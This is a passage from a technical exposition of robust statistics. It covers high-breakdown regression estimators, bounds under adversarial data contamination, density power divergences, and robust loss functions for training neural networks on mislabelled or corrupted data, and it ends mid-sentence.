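In regression, least squares, least absolute deviations and the Huber estimator all have a breakdown point of 1/n, because one point with sufficiently extreme inputs controls the fit. Mizera and Müller point out that this assumes the inputs can be wrong. If an experimenter has fixed them correctly, M-estimators can have high breakdown points. For a line through the origin with inputs 1, 2, …, 10, for example, the Huber estimator withstands any three wild responses, because the three largest inputs add up to 27, which is less than the other seven's total of 28.

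Bounded-influence estimators protect against any single wrong input, but they become less resistant to groups of wrong inputs as the number of coefficients, p, increases. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, cites a 1979 result by Maronna, Bustos and Yohai that the breakdown point of the versions then in use is at most 1/(p+1). This upper limit is 33% for a line with an intercept, 14% for six coefficients and under 5% for twenty.

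This is partly because the bad points can all lie in one direction, while the good points are spread over p directions, so most of the good points' pull acts in other directions. If p = 10, the inputs are spread evenly and each point has weight 1/‖x‖, only 26% of the good points' maximum pull acts against the bad ones, so 21% contamination is enough for breakdown. In practice, the limit is even lower because the weights depend on an estimate of the inputs' spread, which the bad points can also distort.

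Hampel found that 5–10% of the values in ordinary data were wrong. A bounded-influence regression with ten or more coefficients is not guaranteed to withstand contamination at the upper end of that range.

### Estimators that tolerate nearly half

Least squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals. Most attempts to make it robust replaced the square with another function of the residuals. Rousseeuw, developing an idea of Hampel's, instead minimised the median of the squared residuals.

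**Least median of squares** minimises the median of the squared residuals. With a single batch of numbers, the solution is the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains just over half of them. For the sleep data, the shortest interval with six values runs from 0.8 to 1.4, so the estimate is 1.1 hours. For a line, we can repeat this calculation for each possible slope a:

1. Compute y − ax for every point.
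2. Find the shortest interval that contains just over half of these values, and take its midpoint as the intercept.
3. Keep the slope with the shortest interval.

The result is the centre line of the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers just over half of the points. In the six-point example from the regression section, five points lie on y = x, so the strip has zero width and the estimate is the true line, wherever the sixth point is.

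For n observations in general position and p > 1 coefficients, Rousseeuw proved that the least median of squares estimator has a breakdown point of ([n/2] − p + 2)/n, where [·] means rounding down. Minimising a slightly larger ordered residual than the median raises the breakdown point to ([(n−p)/2] + 1)/n. This is the highest value possible for a regression-equivariant estimator, which is one that changes by exactly v when we add xᵀv to every response. With 20 observations and six coefficients, the two values are 30% and 40%.

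Rousseeuw tested the method on 30 good points from the line y = x + 2, with errors of standard deviation 0.2, and 20 bad points clustered around (7, 2).

| Method | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| True line | 1 | 2 |
| Least squares | −0.47 | 5.62 |
| Huber, Mallows and Schweppe | nearly the same as least squares | |
| Repeated median | 0.30 | 3.11 |
| Least median of squares | 0.97 | 2.09 |

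(The repeated median, which Siegel proposed in 1982, takes medians of slopes between pairs of points and also has a breakdown point of 50%.) Rousseeuw chose 40% contamination to exceed the 33% limit for bounded-influence estimators, so the example shows how they fail but not how they perform on ordinary data.

In a second, less extreme example, Rousseeuw replaced four of 20 observations in a data set on the specific gravity of wood and fitted a regression with six coefficients. Only one least-squares residual stood out, and it belonged to a good observation. In the least-median fit, the residuals of all four replaced observations clearly stood out.

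The method's error shrinks only like n^(−1/3), as the shorth's does, so its efficiency tends to zero as the sample grows, and it has no well-defined influence curve. Rousseeuw accepted these drawbacks because he saw the method mainly as a tool for exploring data. He recommended running it alongside least squares and trusting least squares if the two agree.

**Least trimmed squares** minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. Blatna, in *Robust Regression*, notes that h ≈ n/2 gives a breakdown point of 50%, while the default starting fit in the statistical package SAS uses about three quarters of the data and breaks down at around 25%. A common way to compute it alternates between two operations:

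1. Fit least squares to h of the points.
2. Compute the residuals of all n points, select the h points with the smallest ones, and return to step 1.

Neither operation can increase the sum, but the search may end at a local minimum. In the six-point example with h = 4, the search keeps the bad point and stops at a slope of −0.17 if it starts from the ordinary least-squares line, but finds y = x immediately if it starts from the line through two good points.

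Programs therefore try many small random subsets of p points. If 30% of the data are bad and there are six coefficients, 37 subsets give a 99% chance that at least one contains only good points. With twenty coefficients, the same chance requires about 5,800 subsets, or almost five million if half of the data are bad. The exact minimum has a high breakdown point, but the estimate from a program that stops early may not.

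**S-estimators** minimise a smoother measure of the residuals' spread. For each candidate fit, we find the scale S at which

average of ρ(rᵢ/S) = half the maximum of ρ,

where ρ is a bounded loss such as the biweight's. The estimate is the fit with the smallest S. Bad residuals contribute at most the maximum of ρ each, so they can't make S infinite as long as they are fewer than half. To satisfy the equation and also be Fisher consistent for normal errors, the biweight needs c = 1.547. This is a narrow loss that discards or heavily downweights much of the good data, and its efficiency is only 29%.

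**MM-estimators** avoid this trade-off by separating the two tasks. Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, introduced them as a procedure in three stages:

1. Compute a fit with a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate, even if it is inefficient.
2. Compute a robust scale from its residuals and keep it fixed.
3. Starting from the first fit, minimise a wider redescending loss, such as the biweight's with c = 4.685.

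The last stage provides the 95% efficiency. It also preserves the breakdown point, because it starts from a fit whose average loss is at most half the maximum and only lowers that loss. If bad data pulled the fit far away, nearly all the good points, more than half of the sample, would be at the maximum loss. The average would then exceed half the maximum, so the search can't reach such a fit. This argument depends on the starting fit, and SAS's *MM Estimation* warns that if that fit is least trimmed squares, its breakdown value helps determine that of the final estimate.

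| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Least median of squares | 50% | tends to 0 |
| Least trimmed squares, h = n/2 | 50% | 7% |
| Least trimmed squares, h = 3n/4 | 25% | 28% |
| S-estimator, biweight, c = 1.547 | 50% | 29% |
| S-estimator, biweight, c = 2.937 | 25% | 76% |
| MM-estimator, biweight, c = 4.685 | 50% | 95% |

### A high breakdown point with unbounded influence

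All the estimators in this table weight a point only by its residual. The influence curve of an MM-estimator is therefore still ψ(r) times the influence of position, and γ* is infinite even though the breakdown point is 50%.

The consequences appear when contamination is small. The example here is a line through the origin with standard normal inputs and errors. Martin, Yohai and Zamar showed in *Min-Max Bias Robust Regression* that the bounded-influence estimator with the smallest maximum bias uses only the signs of the residuals. With one coefficient, it is the median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ, and no equivariant regression estimate has a smaller maximum bias. Like least median of squares, it breaks down at 50% contamination. The table gives the largest slope error that contamination can cause in large samples.

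| Contamination | Median of ratios | Least median of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.083 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 1.51 |

One per cent of bad data can do 14 times as much damage to least median of squares as to the other estimator, even though both have the same breakdown point. The most damaging points lie far out and exactly on a line with the wrong slope. For small ε, the values in the first column grow in proportion to ε, while those in the second grow in proportion to √ε and so have infinite slope at zero. *A local breakdown property of robust tests in linear regression* (1991) reaches a similar conclusion for all regression estimates based on residuals alone, and finds that bounded-influence estimators can do better locally.

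The comparison reverses as the number of coefficients grows. Martin and colleagues found that the breakdown point of their best bounded-influence estimator then falls towards zero, while that of their best S-estimator stays the same.

An estimator can have both bounded influence and a high breakdown point. He, Simpson and Wang (2000), in *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, describe bounded-influence estimators with redescending scores whose breakdown point doesn't shrink with the dimension and reaches 1/2 for the score of the Cauchy distribution. *A Bounded Influence, High Breakdown, Efficient Regression Estimator* (1993) describes an estimator with both properties and an efficiency above 95% for normal errors.

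Huber thought people had come to attach too much importance to high breakdown points in regression, and he partly blamed his own 1983 paper with Donoho. He called "uncritical insistence on a high (close to 50%) breakdown point" just as foolish as uncritical use of procedures that break down below 5%. The table supports his first criticism, because if 5% of the data are wrong, how far the estimate moves matters much more than whether it would break down at 45%. But his 5% minimum also rules out the older bounded-influence estimators for regressions with twenty or more coefficients. A breakdown point of 20–25% would leave a reasonable margin over the error rates that Hampel reported, unless the errors are concentrated in a small group of observations that determines one of the coefficients.

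### If an adversary chooses the bad data

The finite-sample breakdown point already allows for an adversary because it considers every possible replacement, but the maximum bias does not. An adversary who replaces 10% of a large normal sample can shift the median by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with a maximum bias of 0.14. For a fraction ε, the adversary can shift the median by Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) standard deviations, which is 0.67 at 25% and 1.28 at 40%.

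According to the *Short course*, theory based on influence curves no longer applies to such an adversary. For the median, though, it gives a good approximation if we count the removed observations as well as the added ones. Replacing an observation below the median with one above it takes away an influence of −γ* and adds one of +γ*, so the predicted shift is 2εγ*. At 10% contamination this is 0.251, compared with an exact value of 0.253. The calculation works for a known estimator and a large normal sample, but it is not a guarantee for other estimators or small samples.

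The *Short course* does give a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose the clean data are normal with standard deviation 1, and we want the estimate to be accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. For small δ, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times

ε + √(log(1/δ)/n).

The second term is the ordinary sampling error, which remains even if the adversary does nothing. The first term arises because contamination can make two normal distributions whose means are about ε apart look identical. This argument needs only Huber's contamination model, so the adversary's extra power affects the constant but not the order of the bound. The median attains this order. If we ignore the constants, the two terms are equal at about 1,800 observations when ε = 5% and δ = 1%, and collecting much more data than that hardly helps.

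The first term is larger if we can't assume normal data. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) lists the unavoidable bias for several classes of distributions. It is of order ε for normal distributions, but of order √ε if we know only that the variance is finite. To see why, suppose 1% of a distribution lies 10 standard deviations above the rest. Those values raise the mean by about 0.1 standard deviations, but an adversary who may change 1% of the sample can remove nearly all of them, leaving no evidence in the remaining data that they existed.

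The median of means splits the sample into k random blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One bad observation spoils at most one block, so the method works only if k is more than twice the number of bad observations. With a suitable k, its error has the optimal order √ε for distributions with finite variance, and this guarantee holds up to 40% contamination. The corresponding published limits are 13% for a trimmed mean and 36% for Catoni's M-estimator. These limits are conditions for proven error bounds, so they are not directly comparable with breakdown points.

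Estimators that resist adversarial contamination also help with untampered data from heavy-tailed distributions, where genuine extreme values can pull the sample mean far from the true mean. Assuming only finite variance, the error of the sample mean of n observations that can be guaranteed with probability 1 − δ is of order 1/√(nδ) standard deviations, while the best estimators achieve √(log(1/δ)/n). For 1,000 observations and a failure probability δ of 0.1%, these are 1.0 and 0.08 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors.

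Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, proved that any deterministic, adversarially robust estimator is also reliable on clean data. Suppose an estimator gives an acceptable answer in 90% of samples even after an adversary has changed a fixed fraction of the observations. Its answer is then acceptable on every data set that differs from one of those samples in at most that fraction of observations. Almost every sample is this close to one of them, so the probability of failure on clean data falls exponentially with the sample size n. The estimator must be deterministic because one that failed on a random 5% of its runs could still meet the 90% condition, but its probability of failure would not fall exponentially with n.

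An estimator that is optimal for heavy-tailed data can still be unsafe against an adversary who corrupts the data. Cherapanamjeri and Lee constructed such an estimator for the mean. Anyone using it on corrupted data would first have to remove almost all of the outliers or make them harmless.

### How far the estimate itself moves

These error bounds compare the estimate with the true parameter, so they can obscure how little the bad data changed the estimate. If an adversary changes one of n observations, the usual guarantee is that the median stays within about 1/√n of the truth, but almost all of that error was there before the change.

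Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, measure the shift directly. For a data set X and a fraction η of changed observations, they define

S(X) = sup of ‖T(X′) − T(X)‖ over all X′ that differ from X in at most ηn observations.

The empirical sensitivity is the typical size of S(X) when X is a clean random sample. For the median of an odd number of observations, S(X) is easy to bound because m changes can move the median by at most m places in the ordered sample. Without the value 4.6, the sleep data have nine values and a median of 1.3 hours. One change can move the median by at most 0.1 hours, two by 0.3, three by 0.5 and four by 1.3. Five changes reach the breakdown point and can move it any distance.

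When only one observation is changed, S(X) closely resembles the sample version of γ*, except that it replaces an observation instead of adding one. Averaging over random samples prevents the result from being determined by freak data sets like the earlier one, in which a single change moved the median by a million. Iverson and colleagues show that the median of a normal sample shifts by an amount of order η with high probability, so one change moves it by about 1/n instead of 1/√n.

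They also prove a lower bound for normal data in d dimensions. Any estimator whose ordinary error is of the optimal order √(d/n) must have an empirical sensitivity of at least the order of

η + √(ηd/n).

With one dimension and at least one changed observation, the second term is never larger than the first, so the median attains the bound up to a constant. With many dimensions, the second term can be larger. If n = 10,000, d = 100 and the adversary changes ten observations, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.003. The second term also appears without an adversary, when fresh draws from the correct distribution replace randomly chosen observations.

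## Replacing the likelihood with a robust divergence or loss

All the estimators so far limit what each residual contributes to the fit. Counts, waiting times and class labels often have no natural residual, but a model still gives each possible value a probability or a density. For such data we can instead change the criterion for measuring fit.

Maximum likelihood already minimises a criterion of this kind. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data's density g and a model density f is

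d₀(g, f) = ∫ g log(g/f) = ∫ g log g − ∫ g log f.

Only the last term depends on the model. If we replace g by the sample, that term becomes the average of log f(xᵢ), so minimising the divergence maximises the likelihood. Because of the logarithm, an observation with almost no density under the model has a very large −log f(xᵢ) and pulls the fit towards it. This is why maximum likelihood has an unbounded influence curve for a normal mean.

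### Weighting each observation by its density

Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, replaced the logarithm with a power. For β > 0, the density power divergence, or β-divergence, is

d_β(g, f) = ∫ [f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) f^β g + (1/β) g^(1+β)].

It tends to the Kullback–Leibler divergence as β goes to zero, and equals the squared distance ∫(f − g)² at β = 1. The last term does not depend on the model, and the middle term is an average over g, for which we can substitute the sample average. The estimate therefore minimises

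∫ f_θ^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) (1/n) Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^β.

Let u be the score. The derivative of f_θ^β is β f_θ^β u, so setting the derivative of the criterion to zero gives

(1/n) Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^β u(xᵢ) = ∫ f_θ^(1+β) u.

The equation weights each observation's score by the model density raised to the power β. With β = 0, every weight is 1 and the estimator is maximum likelihood. The right-hand side keeps the estimator Fisher consistent, as the constant a does in Hampel's theorem. The influence curve is bounded if f^β falls fast enough to offset the growth of the score.

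For a normal mean with standard deviation 1, the right-hand side is zero and the equation becomes Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0 with

ψ(r) = r e^(−βr²/2).

This is a redescending M-estimator. From the earlier formulas, E[ψ²] = (1+2β)^(−1.5) and E[ψ′] = (1+β)^(−1.5), so the efficiency is

(E[ψ′])²/E[ψ²] = ((1+2β)/(1+β)²)^1.5.

ψ peaks at r = 1/√β, which gives γ* = (1+β)^1.5 e^(−1/2)/√β. The last column of the table is the largest bias that 10% contamination can cause under Huber's model, in standard deviations.

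| β | Efficiency | γ* | Peak of ψ | Weight at 4 s.d. | Largest bias, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 2.21 | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 94.1% | 1.70 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 1.58 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 1.72 | 1.0 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |

*A note on the asymptotic distribution of the minimum density power divergence estimator* (2006) describes the tuning constant β as raising robustness and lowering efficiency. For a normal mean, however, the gross-error sensitivity γ* is smallest at β = 0.5. Increasing β further makes the estimator ignore distant values sooner, but raises γ* and lowers efficiency.

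At 95% efficiency (β = 0.22), γ* is 1.73, slightly lower than the biweight's 1.77. The most negative slope of ψ is −0.45 for every β, compared with −0.80 for the biweight. With 10% symmetric contamination at the worst distance, the variance is 1.63, compared with 1.70 for the biweight and 1.50 for the Huber estimator.

For the sleep data, with β = 0.25 and the scale fixed at 0.59 hours, the estimate is 1.26 hours. The patient with 4.6 hours has a weight of 0.02. If the 4.6 is recorded as 46, the estimate changes only to 1.25 hours.

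### Choosing β

If the data are clean, using β = 0.5 to estimate a normal mean loses as much precision as discarding 16 of every 100 observations. The loss depends on the model. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) found it negligible for small positive β in the cases it considered. For an example life test, *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) reports efficiencies of 92% and 96% for two parameters even at β = 1, compared with 65% for the normal mean.

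That paper chooses β with a criterion that Warwick and Jones proposed in 2005. For each β on a grid, we estimate the mean squared error by adding the estimated variance to the squared distance between the estimate at that β and a preliminary robust estimate, and we choose the β with the smallest total. A poor preliminary estimate distorts the choice, so a 2021 version by Basak, Basu and Jones uses the estimate at the chosen β as the next preliminary estimate and repeats until β stops changing.

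Estimating the scale as well creates a further risk. With residuals rᵢ and weights wᵢ = e^(−βrᵢ²/(2σ²)), the equation for a normal scale is

σ² = Σ wᵢrᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ − nβ/(1+β)^1.5).

Suppose the model fits a share m of the observations exactly. As σ goes to zero, the criterion falls without limit if m is greater than β/(1+β)^1.5, which is 9% for β = 0.1, 18% for β = 0.25 and 27% for β = 0.5. Two of the ten sleep values are 1.3, so with β = 0.25 the joint fit that minimizes the criterion has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of zero. We have to set a lower limit on σ or use a local minimum where σ is above zero.

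### Full efficiency with resistance to outliers

An estimator can resist outliers even though its influence curve is unbounded. Rudolf Beran showed this in 1977 with the estimator that minimises the Hellinger distance, ∫(√g − √f)². If the model holds, this estimator is fully efficient and has the same influence curve as maximum likelihood. Its γ* is therefore infinite for a normal mean, yet a group of very distant values hardly moves the estimate.

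Bruce Lindsay explained why in *Efficiency versus robustness* (1994). Suppose the data are counts, and let d(x) be the observed share of the value x. The relative excess over the model is δ(x) = d(x)/f(x) − 1. Both estimators solve

Σ A(δ(x)) f(x) u(x) = 0,

where A(δ) = δ for maximum likelihood and A(δ) = 2(√(1+δ) − 1) for Hellinger distance. The two functions have the same value and slope at zero. If the model is right, every δ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and the estimators agree. At an outlier, f(x) is tiny and δ is huge. For δ = 10,000, the Hellinger function is only 198.

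The influence curve does not capture this because it holds x fixed while the contaminating fraction ε goes to zero. δ(x), which is about ε/f(x), then goes to zero too, so the square root has no effect in the limit. Lindsay therefore looked at the curvature of A at zero, which is −1/2 for Hellinger distance and 0 for maximum likelihood.

For example, suppose the data follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and we move 1% of them to the value 10. Maximum likelihood then gives 1.09, as its influence curve predicts, while the Hellinger estimate is 1.0006. The model probability of a 10 is about one in ten million, and the curve describes the Hellinger estimate well only when the fraction moved is far below that. If we instead move the 1% to the value 4, which has a model probability of 1.5%, maximum likelihood gives 1.030 and the Hellinger estimate is 1.027. Hellinger distance therefore protects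 against values that are nearly impossible under the model but gives hardly any protection against wrong values that are plausible under it.

For continuous data, the square root of g requires a smooth estimate of the density. Ghosh and Basu (2016) list the resulting difficulties, including the choice of bandwidth, the running time, bounded ranges and convergence in many dimensions. The criterion is also not a sum over observations, so we can't just add a term when new data arrive. The density power divergence avoids both problems. The second matters for neural networks, because training usually computes the loss on a few examples at a time.

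### Wrong labels in classification

A classification network gives each input a probability pⱼ for each of J classes. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the recorded label. This is maximum likelihood, and it has the same weakness. If the network is nearly certain of the right class and the recorded label is wrong, p_y is close to zero and the loss is very large.

The mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities and a vector with 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. The total is 2(1 − p_y), which never exceeds 2. Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy, from 2018, lies between the two:

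(1 − p_y^q)/q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

The generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − p_y^q)/q, tends to the cross-entropy as q goes to zero and equals half the absolute error at q = 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^q, so the weight is again a power of the probability the model assigns to the label y.

The absolute error tolerates wrong labels for a simple reason. Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other J − 1 classes. The expected loss is then

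(1 − Jη/(J−1)) × (loss with correct labels) + (η/(J−1)) × (sum of the losses for all J labels).

For the absolute error, the sum in the second term is 2(J − 1) whatever the network predicts. The minimum is therefore in the same place as with correct labels, as long as η is below 1 − 1/J, or 90% for ten classes. For the cross-entropy, the sum has no upper limit.

However, a low p_y may mean either that the label is wrong or that the example is difficult. At p_y = 0.01, the gradient's weight is 1 for the cross-entropy, 0.04 for q = 0.7 and 0.01 for q = 1. A network trained with the absolute error therefore learns very slowly from examples it does not yet fit, which include nearly all of them at the start of training.

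Generalised cross-entropy also distorts the probabilities. Its expected value is smallest when pⱼ is proportional to the true probability raised to the power 1/(1 − q). With two classes and q = 0.7, a true probability of 60% is predicted as 79%. The predicted class stays the same, but the network is overconfident. The density power divergence avoids this because it keeps the term Σ pⱼ^(1+β).

The Huber loss adds little in this setting. A label of 0 or 1 never differs from a probability by more than 1, so the usual threshold of 1.345 has no effect and the loss is half the squared error. For class labels, the squared error is the β-divergence with β = 1.

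### Experiments with wrong labels

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, tested a two-parameter family that covers most of these losses. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

(1/A) [Σ pⱼ^(1+β) − ((1+β)/B) p_y^B],

with A = 1 + λ(1−β) and B = β − λ(1−β). λ = 0 gives the β-divergence, and β = 0 with λ = −q gives a multiple of generalised cross-entropy.

Jana and Ghosh used three sets of small images with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They used small networks with two hidden layers for the first two sets and a small, simple convolutional network for the third. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random wrong ones, trained for 250 passes through the data, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled images by six- or seven-fold cross-validation. These are the results for the clothing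 images.

| Loss | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.9% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| β-divergence, β = 0.5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| β-divergence, β = 1 (squared error) | 89.3% | 79.8% | 66.9% |
| Mean absolute error | 79.4% | 79.1% | 74.9% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 87.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| rSDNet, β = 0.1, λ = −0.8 | 87.6% | 86.5% | 86.2% |

The β-divergence on its own does little better than cross-entropy when many labels are wrong. The absolute error, which in theory tolerates uniform noise, loses ten points of accuracy on clean labels. It stays above 95% accuracy on the digits even when half the labels are wrong, but on the photographs it never gets above 10%, the accuracy of guessing.

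The second parameter also helps on the photographs. With β = 0.05 and λ = −0.8, rSDNet reaches 66.2% accuracy on clean labels and 52.7% when 40% of the labels are wrong, compared with 55.9% and 46.8% for generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7. With β = 0, a strong λ makes training erratic. At λ = −0.8, accuracy is then 19% on clean labels and 43% when 30% of the labels are wrong.

Small differences between the methods mean little. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 and rSDNet with β = 0 and λ = −0.7 are the same loss up to a constant and a scale factor, but on the photographs with 10% wrong labels they reached 55% and 45%. Jana and Ghosh tried about thirty parameter settings and based their recommendation (β up to 0.1, λ from −1 to −0.5) partly on the same experiments. Uniform noise is also an easy case. With 40% wrong labels, 60% of the examples in a class still carry the correct label,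 and only about 4% carry each wrong one. Real annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so one wrong label can be much more common than that.

In a separate experiment, an adversarial attack had altered all the training digits. Training with cross-entropy gave 98% to 99% accuracy on similarly altered test images, so a robust loss could hardly improve on it.

Jana and Ghosh prove that rSDNet recovers the true class probabilities, but their proof compares the network's predictions with the full distribution of labels at each input. A training set usually has one label per input, and the average loss over those labels is minimized by different probabilities unless λ = 0 or β = 1. For β = 0.1 and λ = −0.8, the loss in a two-class problem is minimized by predicting 77% for a class whose true probability is 60%.

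### Experiments with wrong responses in regression

In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) used the density power divergence with normal errors for networks that predict a number. Their method, rRNet, alternates between improving the network's weights with σ fixed and finding the best σ with the network fixed. The value of σ starts at the rescaled MAD of the initial residuals and may not fall below 0.001.

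They generated 1,000 data sets for each of seven known functions and corrupted up to 30% of the observations. The table gives the mean squared error on uncorrupted test data for a curve that oscillates faster and faster towards one end. There were 800 training points, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the corrupted errors were centred at 2. Since the test data contain noise, the lowest possible error is 0.010.

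| Loss | Clean | 10% bad | 20% bad | 30% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
| Absolute error | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Huber | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| Biweight | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| rRNet, β = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.315 |
| rRNet, β = 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| rRNet, β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

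Choosing β too small is much more harmful than choosing it too large. With 20% bad data, β = 0.1 gives more than eight times the error of β = 0.3, while on clean data β = 1 gives about a quarter more error than β = 0.3.

The failure of β = 0.1 comes from the loss itself. With 20% bad data, the expected loss, apart from a constant, is about −8.67 for the correct curve with a small σ and −8.81 for a curve that is 0.4 too high with σ = 0.92, so the wrong fit has the lower loss. With 10% bad data, the correct curve has the lower loss, −9.81 compared with −9.14 for the least-squares fit.

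In another test, Ghosh and Jana corrupted the inputs as well as the responses. With 20% bad data, the test error was 0.137 with the absolute-error loss, 0.121 with the Huber loss, 0.006 with the biweight and 0.005 with rRNet at β = 0.1. This agrees with the results for linear regression, where capping the residual does not protect against a distant input but a redescending loss can.

They also compared the methods on real data sets for aircraft-wing noise, concrete strength and the Boston house prices that Welsch had analysed. The best β (0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively) reduced the cross-validated error by 22%, 22% and 16% relative to least squares, and the biweight reduced it by 21%, 14% and 13%. The error measure ignored the largest 20% of the errors, which favours methods that give difficult observations little weight. Ghosh and Jana also chose the best β by the same score they reported.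 Their version of least trimmed squares matched ordinary least squares to every printed digit on all three data sets, so it probably trimmed nothing.

### What the theorems cover

At the correct model, the influence of a response t at the training input xᵢ on the weights of an rRNet network is the product of two factors, as in linear regression. The first is proportional to r e^(−βr²/(2σ²)), where r is the residual t − μ(xᵢ) and μ is the network's prediction, and is bounded for every β > 0. The second is the influence of position, in which the gradient of μ(xᵢ) with respect to the weights replaces the input.

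The theory bounds the influence of a wrong response at any given input, but it bounds the influence over all inputs only if the gradients are bounded. With ReLU activations, which return max(0, z), the gradient grows in proportion to the input. Sigmoid activations level off, which keeps the gradient bounded in Ghosh and Jana's example with a single input variable, but generally not with two or more. A hidden node depends on the input only through a weighted sum w·x, so the input can move arbitrarily far in a direction that leaves the sum unchanged. The sigmoid's slope then stays the same while the gradient with respect to w keeps growing. People often scale every input variable to a fixed range, which bounds the gradient.

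For rSDNet, Jana and Ghosh add a distant input but assume that its label still follows the true probabilities. If the network can represent those probabilities exactly, the input has no influence. Otherwise, its influence is bounded if the gradients are bounded. Neither paper's influence curve covers an arbitrary new input paired with an arbitrary wrong label.

Robustness to wrong responses does not always require a new divergence. Under maximum likelihood, a response has bounded influence on the network's weights if the assumed error density has exponential tails, as the Laplace density does. But its influence on the estimated scale is unbounded for all the error densities that Ghosh and Jana allow.

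They also prove that rRNet has a breakdown point of 50% for every β between 0 and 1, yet β = 0.1 failed with 20% bad data. The theorem concerns bad responses that go to infinity. A fit that includes them needs an ever larger σ, and its loss shrinks towards zero in proportion to σ^(−β), so minimising the loss eventually selects the correct fit. For β = 0.1, this factor halves only when σ grows about a thousandfold. Minimising the loss can therefore still select a fit that includes bad data at a moderate distance, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

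The theorem also assumes that the full distribution of responses at each input is known. With one response per input, a large network can fit many points exactly, and the criterion then falls without limit as σ shrinks. The network for the oscillating curve had 10,351 weights for 800 points, and with β = 0.3 it would have to fit only about 20% of the points exactly for this to happen. The good results therefore probably depend on the starting value of σ and on training finding a useful local minimum. Ghosh and Jana's convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

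### Influence when the curvature is singular

To compute an influence curve, we divide a point's gradient by the curvature of the expected loss. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix H, and we solve

H × IF = −(gradient at the point).

If H is singular, the weights can change in some direction without changing the loss to second order. Adding any multiple of that direction to a solution gives another solution, so the curve is not unique.

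The smallest example is a network with two weights in a row, μ(x) = a·b·x. Let a = 2 and b = 3, so the slope is 6, and suppose an extra observation raises the slope by 0.13. To first order, a could rise by 0.03 and b by 0.02, or a could stay the same and b rise by 0.065. The observation therefore has a well-defined influence on the slope but not on each weight. Ghosh and Jana use the solution with the smallest overall change in the weights, which here is the first.

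The predictions of larger networks are not always well defined in this sense either. The prediction at a new input is unique if the gradient there is a combination of the gradients at the training inputs. With 800 training points and 10,351 weights, the training gradients span at most 800 of the 10,351 dimensions. The gradient at a new input may well lie partly outside that span, which makes the influence on the prediction there ambiguous. The ambiguous part doesn't depend on the wrong response, so the curve is still bounded in t.

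Ghosh and Jana assume that two sets of weights give the same predictions only if a known symmetry connects them, such as swapping two hidden nodes. This assumption can fail when the network has more nodes than it needs. If a spare node has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the predictions. Their basic formula also requires activations with two continuous derivatives. For ReLU, they use smooth approximations and take the limit.

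All these results concern an idealised population. Researchers also estimate influence from a trained network to find out which training examples affected a prediction, a method Koh and Liang popularised in 2017. The usual calculation adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction to make H invertible. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, reducing this constant from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the estimated influence by 5.5, so the estimate can depend largely on an arbitrary setting.

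In 2021 Samyadeep Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that such estimates are fragile in deep networks. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the estimates often accurately approximate how the network would change if we altered one example's weight while keeping the other predictions and the network's weights close to their current values. The estimates don't reliably predict the result of retraining without that example, but they can still help to find mislabelled data. Ghosh and Jana wrote in February 2026 that researchers still do not agree on how to interpret influence estimates from trained networks, and for that reason they analysed the population version.

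## Bounding each example's gradient in training

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ in small steps against the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of examples. One example's gradient can be arbitrarily long, so a single bad example can dominate a step. Per-example clipping shortens every gradient g that is longer than a fixed norm c and leaves the others unchanged:

clip(g) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖).

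If training with small steps settles anywhere, it settles where the clipped gradients sum to zero:

Σ clip(gᵢ(θ)) = 0.

This is the estimating equation of an M-estimator. Its ψ-function is the clipped gradient, a vector whose length never exceeds c.

### The link to bounded-influence regression

For linear regression with squared loss r²/2, the gradient of one example is −r·x, where r is the residual and x the vector of inputs. Its length is |r| ‖x‖, so clipping turns r·x into

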